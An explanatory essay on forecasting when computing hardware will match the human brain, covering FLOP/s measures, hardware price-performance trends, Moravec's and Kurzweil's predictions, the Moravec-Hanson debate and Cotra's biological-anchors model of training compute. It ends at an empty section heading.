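# Forecasting Human-Brain-Equivalent Computing and Its Business and Military Impact

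## What it means for a computer to match the brain

Brain-equivalent computing is enough computing power to do what a human brain does, given the right software. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive. Two of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, compared the rising speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's. Company strategists and defence planners are interested because they want to know when machines will do the work of clerks, analysts or soldiers, and at what price. But the term refers only to hardware, and a computer can be fast enough to match a brain even if nobody has a program that would make it do so.

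### Speed, memory and the movement of data

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. A machine's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these operations it does each second. The quantities are so large that people write them as powers of ten and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

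The fastest machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen. It kept first place in November 2026 at 2.198 exaflop/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That score comes from Linpack, a test that times a computer on a large set of linear equations. In June, TOP500 (2026) listed the same machine at 7.92 exaflop/s on a test that allows less precise arithmetic, but at 0.022 exaflop/s, lower by a factor of 360, on HPCG, a test in which processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

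The ranking also typically omits AI clusters, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They put the theoretical peak of one such cluster, xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus, at over 100 exaflop/s, though in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than Linpack requires. The ranking may be becoming less representative. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the lowest turnover in its history, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres' demand for new hardware.

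Besides being fast enough, a machine needs enough memory to hold the numbers it is working on. It also needs enough bandwidth, the rate at which it can move those numbers between memory and processor and from chip to chip, to keep its processors busy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain requires about 0.1 petaflop/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, is fast enough to run this model but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. The model therefore needs four to seven GPUs just to fit, and the traffic between them becomes another constraint.

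This imbalance has long been getting worse. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to roughly a 59,000-fold gain in speed, a 110-fold gain in memory bandwidth and a 29-fold gain in bandwidth between chips. Engineers call the result the memory wall, and it severely limits brain models. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on large brain simulations, cites a model of the mouse cortex that occupied more than nine-tenths of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model achieved an estimated 7.3 petaflop/s, compared with Fugaku's score of 442 petaflop/s on the Linpack benchmark. Forecasts that count only FLOP/s will therefore tend to give too early a date for this kind of simulation.

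### Hardware and software, running and training

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), investigated how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises his conclusion that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

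Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain how to interpret such a number. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge and has one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge is also brick, the townspeople can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough. They will not learn the minimum, because the old bridge may have more bricks than it needs. If the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it makes little sense until someone says what the new bridge has to carry. Carlsmith therefore looks for a sufficient budget of FLOP/s and is wary of talk of equivalence. "Brain-equivalent" is likewise best read as "enough to match the brain", and a computer with enough processing power would still need the right software, just as a town with enough bricks still needs a design.

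The design of a modern AI system comes mostly from training, the computation that produces a model, as distinct from running, the computation that uses it. Programmers run an unfinished version over and over, adjusting it as they go, instead of writing out the rules by which it plays a game or labels a photograph. This lets them use computation and data to produce software that they would not know how to write directly. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained on about five million games of Go, which would take a person playing ten games a day nearly 1,400 years.

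The computing power needed to run a model is also measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, while the computation needed to train it is measured as a total, in FLOP. A machine at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs a little under 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that machine would need more than three centuries to train it, even if it could run the trained model easily. A computer that can run a human-level system may therefore be far too slow to train one, even if its operators had the data and knew what to train.

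### Three things called human-level

People use "human-level" to describe hardware with enough raw computing power to match the brain, an emulation of a brain, or a system that does human work. Any of these can be developed without the others.

Existing hardware already exceeds Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In 2020 he put Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, at some 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a $10,000 GPU at up to 10¹⁴, so ten of those GPUs would have reached 10¹⁵ on paper for $100,000. LineShine exceeds the figure about 2,000 times over. If the requirement is 10²¹ instead, LineShine falls short by a factor of about 450, while Colossus was already within a factor of ten, though its speed is counted in less precise 16-bit arithmetic. Some published figures for emulation are far higher. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg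 and Nick Bostrom, where the figure depends on how much biological detail the model must include. The top of that range is hundreds of billions of times LineShine's speed.

An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. A simulation, in this usage, need only reproduce the brain's outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

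To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring and measurements of how its cells behave, and faster computers do not supply the measurements. Nobody has mapped a whole human brain down to its synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. The largest piece imaged in that detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them in the original release. Work on insects is much further along. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which contains over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, half a million times as many.

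Researchers have run models with as many neurons as the human brain. One team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 GPUs and estimated their connections from brain scans made up of three-millimetre cubes. *CerebroSim* describes a simulator for LineShine at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the usual estimates for a human brain. These models are roughly the size of the brain, but they do not emulate any particular person's brain because the necessary wiring is unknown.

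A real emulation might still be useless as a worker. A computer with enough memory can run a brain model slowly, so an emulation could come before hardware fast enough to run it in real time. The 14,012-GPU model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that pace, simulating an eight-hour working day would take three to six weeks. The two reference designs for which Zanichelli and colleagues calculate hardware needs also omit the lasting synaptic changes that underlie learning, so an emulation built to either design could not form new memories and would be hard to train on the job.

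A system can do human work without copying a brain, and some tasks take very little computing. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with something like human accuracy, using about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People recognise perhaps ten images a second. At that rate the classifier uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of his central figure for the brain. The comparison makes the machine look more capable than it is, because doctored pictures can fool such classifiers in ways that would not trouble a person, and labelling photographs is a small part of anybody's job. Still, it shows that machines can match people on individual tasks well before they match them in general. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Studies disagree about which work counts, so two forecasts of "AGI" may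 well be about different events.

### The five steps of a forecast

Getting from a computer's speed to a claim about jobs or armies takes five steps. For example, a firm that employs clerks might want to know when a $10,000 machine could replace one. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

1. Target: decide how much computing matches a brain. The firm picks 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. Trend: measure how fast hardware improves. The firm cares about price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Suppose that $10,000 buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s today, and ten times more with each decade.
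3. Crossing date: find when the trend meets the target. The gap is a factor of 100, or two decades, so the machine matches the brain in twenty years.
4. Link to ability: say what a machine with that much power can do. The firm assumes that it can do whatever a clerk does.
5. Consequences: say what people will do about it. Over a five-year life the machine costs $2,000 a year and a clerk costs $50,000, so the firm expects to have no clerks.

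Errors in the target or the trend shift the predicted crossing date by years. The date is today if the true target is 10¹⁴ and forty years away if it is 10¹⁸. Carlsmith's central and upper figures are six orders of magnitude apart, which on this trend leaves the date uncertain by sixty years.

The link to ability can fail in a different way, by making the forecast date irrelevant. In twenty years the firm may own a very fast machine but have no program that can do its clerks' work. Or somebody may train a clerical program that needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, in which case the firm could replace its clerks well before that date. The consequences also depend on things other than computing speed, such as the cost of checking the machine's work, who is legally liable for its errors, and whether customers accept it. Cheaper clerical work might also lead the firm to want more of it.

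Planners ask for a date anyway, because they must commit money long before they know the answer. A company signs a fifteen-year lease on offices for staff it may not need. A navy orders a ship that will serve for thirty years or more and must decide now how many sailors it will carry. The two need different dates. The company wants to know when the machine becomes cheap. Defence planners also worry that a rival willing to bear the expense will get there first, so the largest machine a government can afford matters to them as much as the price per FLOP/s. On Carlsmith's central estimate and his 2020 hardware figures, a government could already buy 400 times the computing power needed to match the brain, while a firm with $10,000 could buy only a tenth of it.

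Neither planner could have predicted from those numbers what the machines would be able to do. Carlsmith had both the estimate and the hardware figures in 2020, and he wrote that even if his best guesses were right, they did not imply that AI systems as capable as the human brain would appear any time soon.

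## Turning a hardware trend into a date

With a target for the brain and a growth rate for hardware, a forecaster can work out the crossing date in one line:

years to parity = ln(target ÷ present power per dollar) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the target is the brain's requirement in FLOP/s divided by what a buyer would pay for that much computing. If hardware must improve 100-fold and doubles every year, it will reach parity in ln 100 ÷ ln 2, or 6.6, years. A negative answer means hardware passed the target that many years ago.

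Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from sales that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by the number of bits in each number converts this to FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 9×10¹³ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The conversion assumes that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, which is only roughly true of the newest chips.

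Epoch AI has published two growth factors, 1.37 and 1.49 a year. The table shows the formula's results for brain requirements from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which extend a factor of 100 either side of Carlsmith's central figure.

| Brain's requirement (FLOP/s) | Years from end of 2025 until $1,000 buys it, at 1.49 a year | The same, at 1.37 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | −5.4 | −6.9 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
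| 10¹⁵ | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| 10¹⁶ | 11.9 | 15.1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 17.7 | 22.4 |

Each factor of ten in the target moves the date by 5.8 years at the faster rate and 7.3 at the slower, so the dates for the full range of targets span 23 or 29 years. Uncertainty about growth matters much less, at least for nearby targets, and shifts the date for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by under two years. As a rough check on the top row, $1,000 bought up to 10¹³ FLOP/s at Carlsmith's 2020 GPU price, and the formula puts the crossing at about that time.

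### Why the growth rates differ

The figure of 1.49 is based on what customers bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total speed of the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. The older figure of 1.37 is based on leading GPUs at their launch prices. For that series, Epoch AI also added an eighth of the cost of the surrounding eight-GPU server to each GPU's price, and adjusted for inflation with a price index for the data industry. Including server costs can make gains in the chips themselves look smaller, and launch prices don't include later discounts. The price of Nvidia's H100, for example, fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

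The newer series is also short. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The older figure falls just inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66% a year, so the two estimates may not conflict. A longer comparison supports the faster rate, although a single pair of chips is weak evidence. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 of 2016, which works out at 49% a year over nine years.

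Most earlier estimates were of slower growth. In a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (1.33-fold growth a year), and judged a two-year doubling time too aggressive. Since 2023 the doubling time has been 1.7 years. Estimates in the older studies Epoch AI reviewed varied more widely, from 5 to 15 years for a tenfold gain.

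The rate of improvement also depends on which resource the buyer needs. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar 31%, before adjusting for inflation. Memory per dollar grew only 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar 8%. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes 27 years for memory and 31 for bandwidth, which could delay the date for a memory-limited brain model by decades.

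*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, shows how widely the answer can vary when every input is uncertain. It uses the same formula but assumes a budget of $2.6 million, roughly the cost of hiring a person at $100 an hour around the clock for three years. With growth factors from 1.16 to 1.78, its answers range from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Both extremes use the slowest growth rate. At the fastest rate, the same gaps give a range from about 3 years in the past to 11 years in the future.

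AI Impacts' target ranged from 0.4×10¹⁰ to 13×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. It gave a 30% chance that hardware had already reached the target, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 is about 9×10¹⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic, far above the bottom of the target range and about a year's growth below the top. The 25% now looks too high for a date after 2040, unless matching the brain takes more computing than AI Impacts assumed or requires more precise arithmetic.

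### Whose computer counts

Moravec and Kurzweil both used a $1,000 device as their yardstick, but for some purposes the speed of the largest machine, or of all the world's AI hardware, may be more relevant. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The world's stock exceeded the equivalent of 15 million in January, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is roughly Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

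| Hardware | FLOP/s | Number format | Brains, at 10¹⁵ each | Brains, at 10¹⁷ each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of average AI chips, end of 2025 | 9×10¹³ | 16-bit | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| LineShine, November 2026 | 2.2×10¹⁸ | 64-bit | 2,200 | 22 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5×10²¹ | 16-bit | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| World stock of AI chips, January 2026 | 1.5×10²² | 16-bit | 15 million | 150,000 |

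Colossus 2 is about 17 million times as fast as $1,000 of chips. At Epoch AI's growth rates, $1,000 of chips would take 42 to 53 years to match it. The choice between these machines therefore changes the forecast date by more than the choice between a brain requirement of 10¹³ FLOP/s and one of 10¹⁷.

Large machines also need a different growth factor in the formula, because their computing power grows with spending as well as with better chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about tenfold in two and a half years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year in its most recent comparison. At that pace, it would reach nearly 40 million H100-equivalents by January 2027.

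Electricity use offers a rough check on the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the January stock needs over 10 gigawatts. Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic efficiency for AI hardware in use. Multiplying the two gives 10²² FLOP/s, about two-thirds of the total calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

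The AI entries in the table would be much lower if they were measured at higher numerical precision. Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, does 6.7×10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. At the growth rates above, that difference equals seven to nine years of progress.

Lower precision raises the count instead. Sharma lists Nvidia's B200 at 4×10¹² operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic and 4×10¹³ in 4-bit. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed by skipping zeros and helps only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. On the same generous terms, one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips does about 5×10¹⁶ operations a second, equivalent to fifty brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Many AI models run well at such low precision, but a detailed simulation of nerve cells might not.

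### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), a figure he scaled up from the retina. He thought the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of that. But he did not expect anyone to tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when real humans were plentiful and cheap. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He forecast that suitable hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030.

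His date depended heavily on which period's growth rate he extrapolated. By his account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. An AI researcher's machine had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so the target was 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings away. Such machines would have reached it in 2015 at the late-1990s rate, in 2024 at the 1980s rate and in 2033 at the postwar rate.

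Comparing Moravec's target with modern chips requires converting MIPS into FLOP/s. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used an empirical relation between the two measures and got 3×10¹³ FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's sales data, $1,000 of AI chips reached that speed in 16-bit arithmetic in early 2023 and nearly three times that speed by the end of 2025. Moravec was therefore right by his own measure of speed. The comparison slightly favours him because it includes the price of only part of a data-centre chip, without the server the chip needs, and counts the operations the chip does best.

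He also forecast memory, but he was much too optimistic. He observed that computers had always had about a megabyte of memory per MIPS and estimated that the brain had a similar ratio, so his humanlike machine would need 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. An H100, which costs $26,000, has 80 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that. The ratio he relied on did not hold for AI chips.

Moravec later pushed his date back. Grace quotes him as writing in 2009 that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which meant 2029 to 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that hardware prices in 2015 were still close to Moravec's original curve. On speed alone, his first forecast has been more accurate than the revision. Perhaps he was looking at the general-purpose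 processors in home computers while graphics chips were improving the most.

Kurzweil used the same $1,000 budget but a much higher target. He put the brain's speed at 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second in 1999 and 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a $1,000 device would match the brain by 2019, and around 2001 he gave dates of 2020 and the early 2020s. He expected the software to take until about 2030.

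Kurzweil's forecast was too early even with the lower of those figures. At Carlsmith's 2020 prices, $1,000 bought about a thousandth of the computing power Kurzweil had specified. At the end of 2025 it bought about 1/110, or about 1/30 if 4-bit operations are counted. At Epoch AI's growth rates, $1,000 would buy the full amount in 16-bit arithmetic between 2037 and 2041.

Most of the difference between the two scores comes from the targets. Kurzweil's target was about 330 times Moravec's, a difference of 15 to 18 years at today's growth rates. Moravec's success therefore shows that he read the hardware trend fairly well, but it is little evidence about whether 3×10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for a mind. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, offered an estimate 100 times higher, which would move Moravec's crossing to the mid-2030s.

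Both men might also have chosen the wrong budget. Grace thought someone would build a humanlike AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, because a machine that could replace a worker would earn far more than $1,000. A budget 1,000 times larger brings the date forward by 17 to 22 years at Epoch AI's rates. Grace's estimate was a bit over a decade, because she assumed prices fell tenfold every four years.

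The assumed rate at which computing costs fall mattered more for her later dates. She calculated that running a brain in 2015 would have cost $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate and $1 trillion an hour if a computer had to simulate the chemistry inside cells. For three levels of biological detail, she expected the cost to fall to $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055. If costs fall by a factor of 1.49 a year, those dates become 2032 to 2073. If the factor is 1.37, they become 2037 to 2088.

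### The typical researcher's computer or the largest one

The crossing date would be of little use for predicting intelligent machines unless hardware drove progress in AI, so Moravec also argued that it did. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, but the typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS to run on. Early researchers had used the largest machines of their day, but funding per project fell, and by the 1980s researchers were working on cheap workstations. He thought this lack of computing power was why AI had stagnated for thirty years, and that AI began to advance after 1990 because researchers' machines started doubling in power every year.

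In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found the argument ambiguous about whether progress followed the median researcher's computer or the largest one available to any researcher. If it followed the median, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it followed the largest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a powerful machine before 1990, and Hanson thought that some did. He also pointed out that many researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they believed the obstacle was a lack of encoded knowledge, and faster computers would not obviously help with those.

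Moravec replied that the powerful machines had been of little use. He had spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. Pooling the money to give all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have increased their power 100-fold, an advantage of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%.

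Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, even this trade would have been worth making. Moravec then turned his intuition into a small model. It assumes that AI needs 100 million MIPS, that a standard workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with standard machines succeed in year 20. If the funder keeps only 125 of them and spends the savings on hardware, the machines are ready in year 17. With ten researchers, each with $10 million a year to spend on computing, the machines are ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

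Hanson noted that the model leaves out how the rate of successful experiments depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines, which would settle the question. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop work now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had enormous computers, but maintained that computing power was limiting progress under the conditions of 1998.

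Those conditions have changed, which favours basing the forecast on the largest machine. When another commentator suggested spending tens of millions of dollars on a supercomputer for AI, Moravec answered that it would cost hundreds of millions and that too few people saw the need. He allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might one day give its researchers much more power. Companies now build data centres like Colossus 2 for AI, so a forecast tied to the $1,000 machine would miss the hardware that runs the leading systems. Hanson's point about knowledge is harder to dismiss, since neither side of the exchange offered a way to measure how much of the obstacle was hardware.

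### Why trends bend

All of these dates assume a constant growth rate. Engineers have often given detailed reasons to expect a slowdown, and Moravec described two waves of such warnings. In the mid-1970s, the smallest features on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and engineers worried about heat, stray radiation and random variation between components. Manufacturers overcame these problems with shorter wavelengths, lower voltages and better insulation, and progress sped up. By the second wave, in 1996, features were nearing 0.1 micrometres and a new factory cost close to $1 billion. Moravec expected the industry to get past these limits with components that exploit quantum interference. Instead, much of the gain in AI chips came from running many simple, specialised processors in parallel.

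Current chips still use far more energy than the known physical minimum. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3.5×10²⁰ elementary bit-operations per joule, while Sharma's best figure for current chips is about 4×10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule. The gap is smaller than it looks because each arithmetic operation involves many bit-operations. Manufacturing limits are closer. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia's chips had grown nearly as large as a single exposure of the printing equipment permits, so the company began joining two pieces of silicon into one processor. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers also brought a large gain, but designers cannot repeat it many times because few bits are left to remove.

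Prices can shift the curve without any change in engineering. Epoch AI's average of 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar is based mostly on Nvidia hardware, which carries a high profit margin. Google's TPU v6e, which it designed mainly for its own data centres, reaches 3.6×10¹² when priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. That difference shifts the formula's crossing date by two and a half to three years. Stronger competition could bring the date forward by reducing margins, and a shortage could delay it.

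Energy constrains large machines more than small ones. Leading AI chips become about 40% more efficient each year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). The H100 does up to 1.4×10¹² FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, so it needs about 700 watts to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. This hardly matters to the owner of a $1,000 device. But if the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency only 1.4-fold, its power demand will rise tenfold in less than four years. Power supply could therefore slow the growth of the world total while the price of a small machine continued to fall on schedule.

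Specialised designs have made the trend steeper. Dan Clemmensen, another commentator on Moravec's paper, objected in 1998 that it assumed a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped but suspected that "the advantage may be fleeting", because ordinary processors had usually caught up. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that do little except multiply and add blocks of numbers. Together with earlier support for 16-bit arithmetic, they made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster, and the advantage has lasted.

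The same specialisation has made some other work slower. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since declined, because the company gives more of each chip to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. For brain simulations that need 64-bit numbers, each new top Nvidia chip since then has been slower and more expensive.

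## From running a brain-sized model to training one

In theory, the Colossus 2 data centre could run 150,000 models at once, each needing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Using 2020 methods, it could take anywhere from eleven weeks to two trillion years to train one of them, depending on how much experience the model would need to perform well.

Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when such training might become affordable. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, to estimate how much computation the training would require. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she pictured as powerful enough to raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

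### How the cost of training adds up

For most of her estimates, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds here measure the model's own experience, which fast hardware can simulate in much less real time. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed ten times as much for the model because she thought 2020 designs were probably less efficient than the brain.

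The number of examples depends on how many parameters the model has, which are the values that training adjusts. Cotra estimated from theory and past training runs that a model needs about 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8 examples. She gave her brain-sized model about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. A model ten times the size needs ten times the computation for each second of experience and 6.3 times as many examples, so training it takes 63 times the computation.

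One of her cases is a program that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3×10⁹ parameters and running at 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and that each training example would last an hour. The formula gives about 65 billion examples and 2×10²⁵ FLOP. At 2020 prices that would have cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

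Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the length of an example, which she called the effective horizon. This is roughly how long a model must act before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be judged almost at once, but a model that is learning how to learn might need months, because it takes that long to tell a fast learner from a slow one. Cotra thought a transformative system would probably need this ability, because the standard training algorithm learns much more slowly than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 years of play, while human professionals need a few years. Evolution presumably selected animals for quick learning over whole generations, so her naive guess for the horizon was months or years.

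She also saw several ways to shorten it. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward actions that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth. Programmers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Some skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.

To show how sensitive the average horizon is, Cotra supposed that a fixed share of the examples teaches the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder teaches those with the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the average from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the computation needed for training by about 150,000.

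### Six anchors

Cotra split the horizons into short, medium and long, and added three other anchors. The weights in the table are her probabilities that each anchor describes the least training compute that would work with 2020 methods. The last column is her median divided by Colossus 2's rated speed. She drew each input from a range, so her medians need not equal the product of the central values.

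| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person growing up, with a penalty for cruder methods | 10²⁸ | 5% | 11 weeks |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 210 years |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3×10³³ | 10% | 63,000 years |
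| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 630,000 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 billion years |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 trillion years |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% | – |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a factor that was somewhat arbitrary by her own account. She based it partly on a comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, in which the technology took one to three orders of magnitude more energy to run but cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make. Training seemed to her more like making something than running it.

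To estimate the computation evolution performed, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. If 10²¹ of these creatures were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, they performed 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Cotra thought researchers could probably do better than this, because natural populations are wastefully large and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was much more capable than an early jellyfish. She therefore estimated a probability of about 90% that evolution's total, or less, would be enough.

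The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched over compact genomes, about 750 megabytes for humans, that each built a much larger brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything similar. Mice have genomes about as large as ours, so if genome size determined the number of training examples needed, teaching a mouse-like model to pick up new video games would have cost only $2.25 million. Various attempts to do this had all failed.

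Cotra used a similar argument to discount the lowest compute requirements. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a somewhat larger run could have transformed the economy, some rich company would probably have paid for it already. Cotra therefore ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon's, and raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

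### Spending, chip prices and better methods

Cotra expected bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better methods to close the gap. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists her assumptions about all three. Cotra thought a company would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, which meant doubling the largest budget every six months. She expected $100 billion by 2040, or a doubling about every two years after 2025. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, a ceiling she chose with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better methods to halve the amount needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

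Together, these trends multiply what a training run can achieve by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 each year after 2025. The model gave about an 8% chance that enough computation would be available by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives 2052 as the year the chance reaches 50%. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

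### What the 2026 review found

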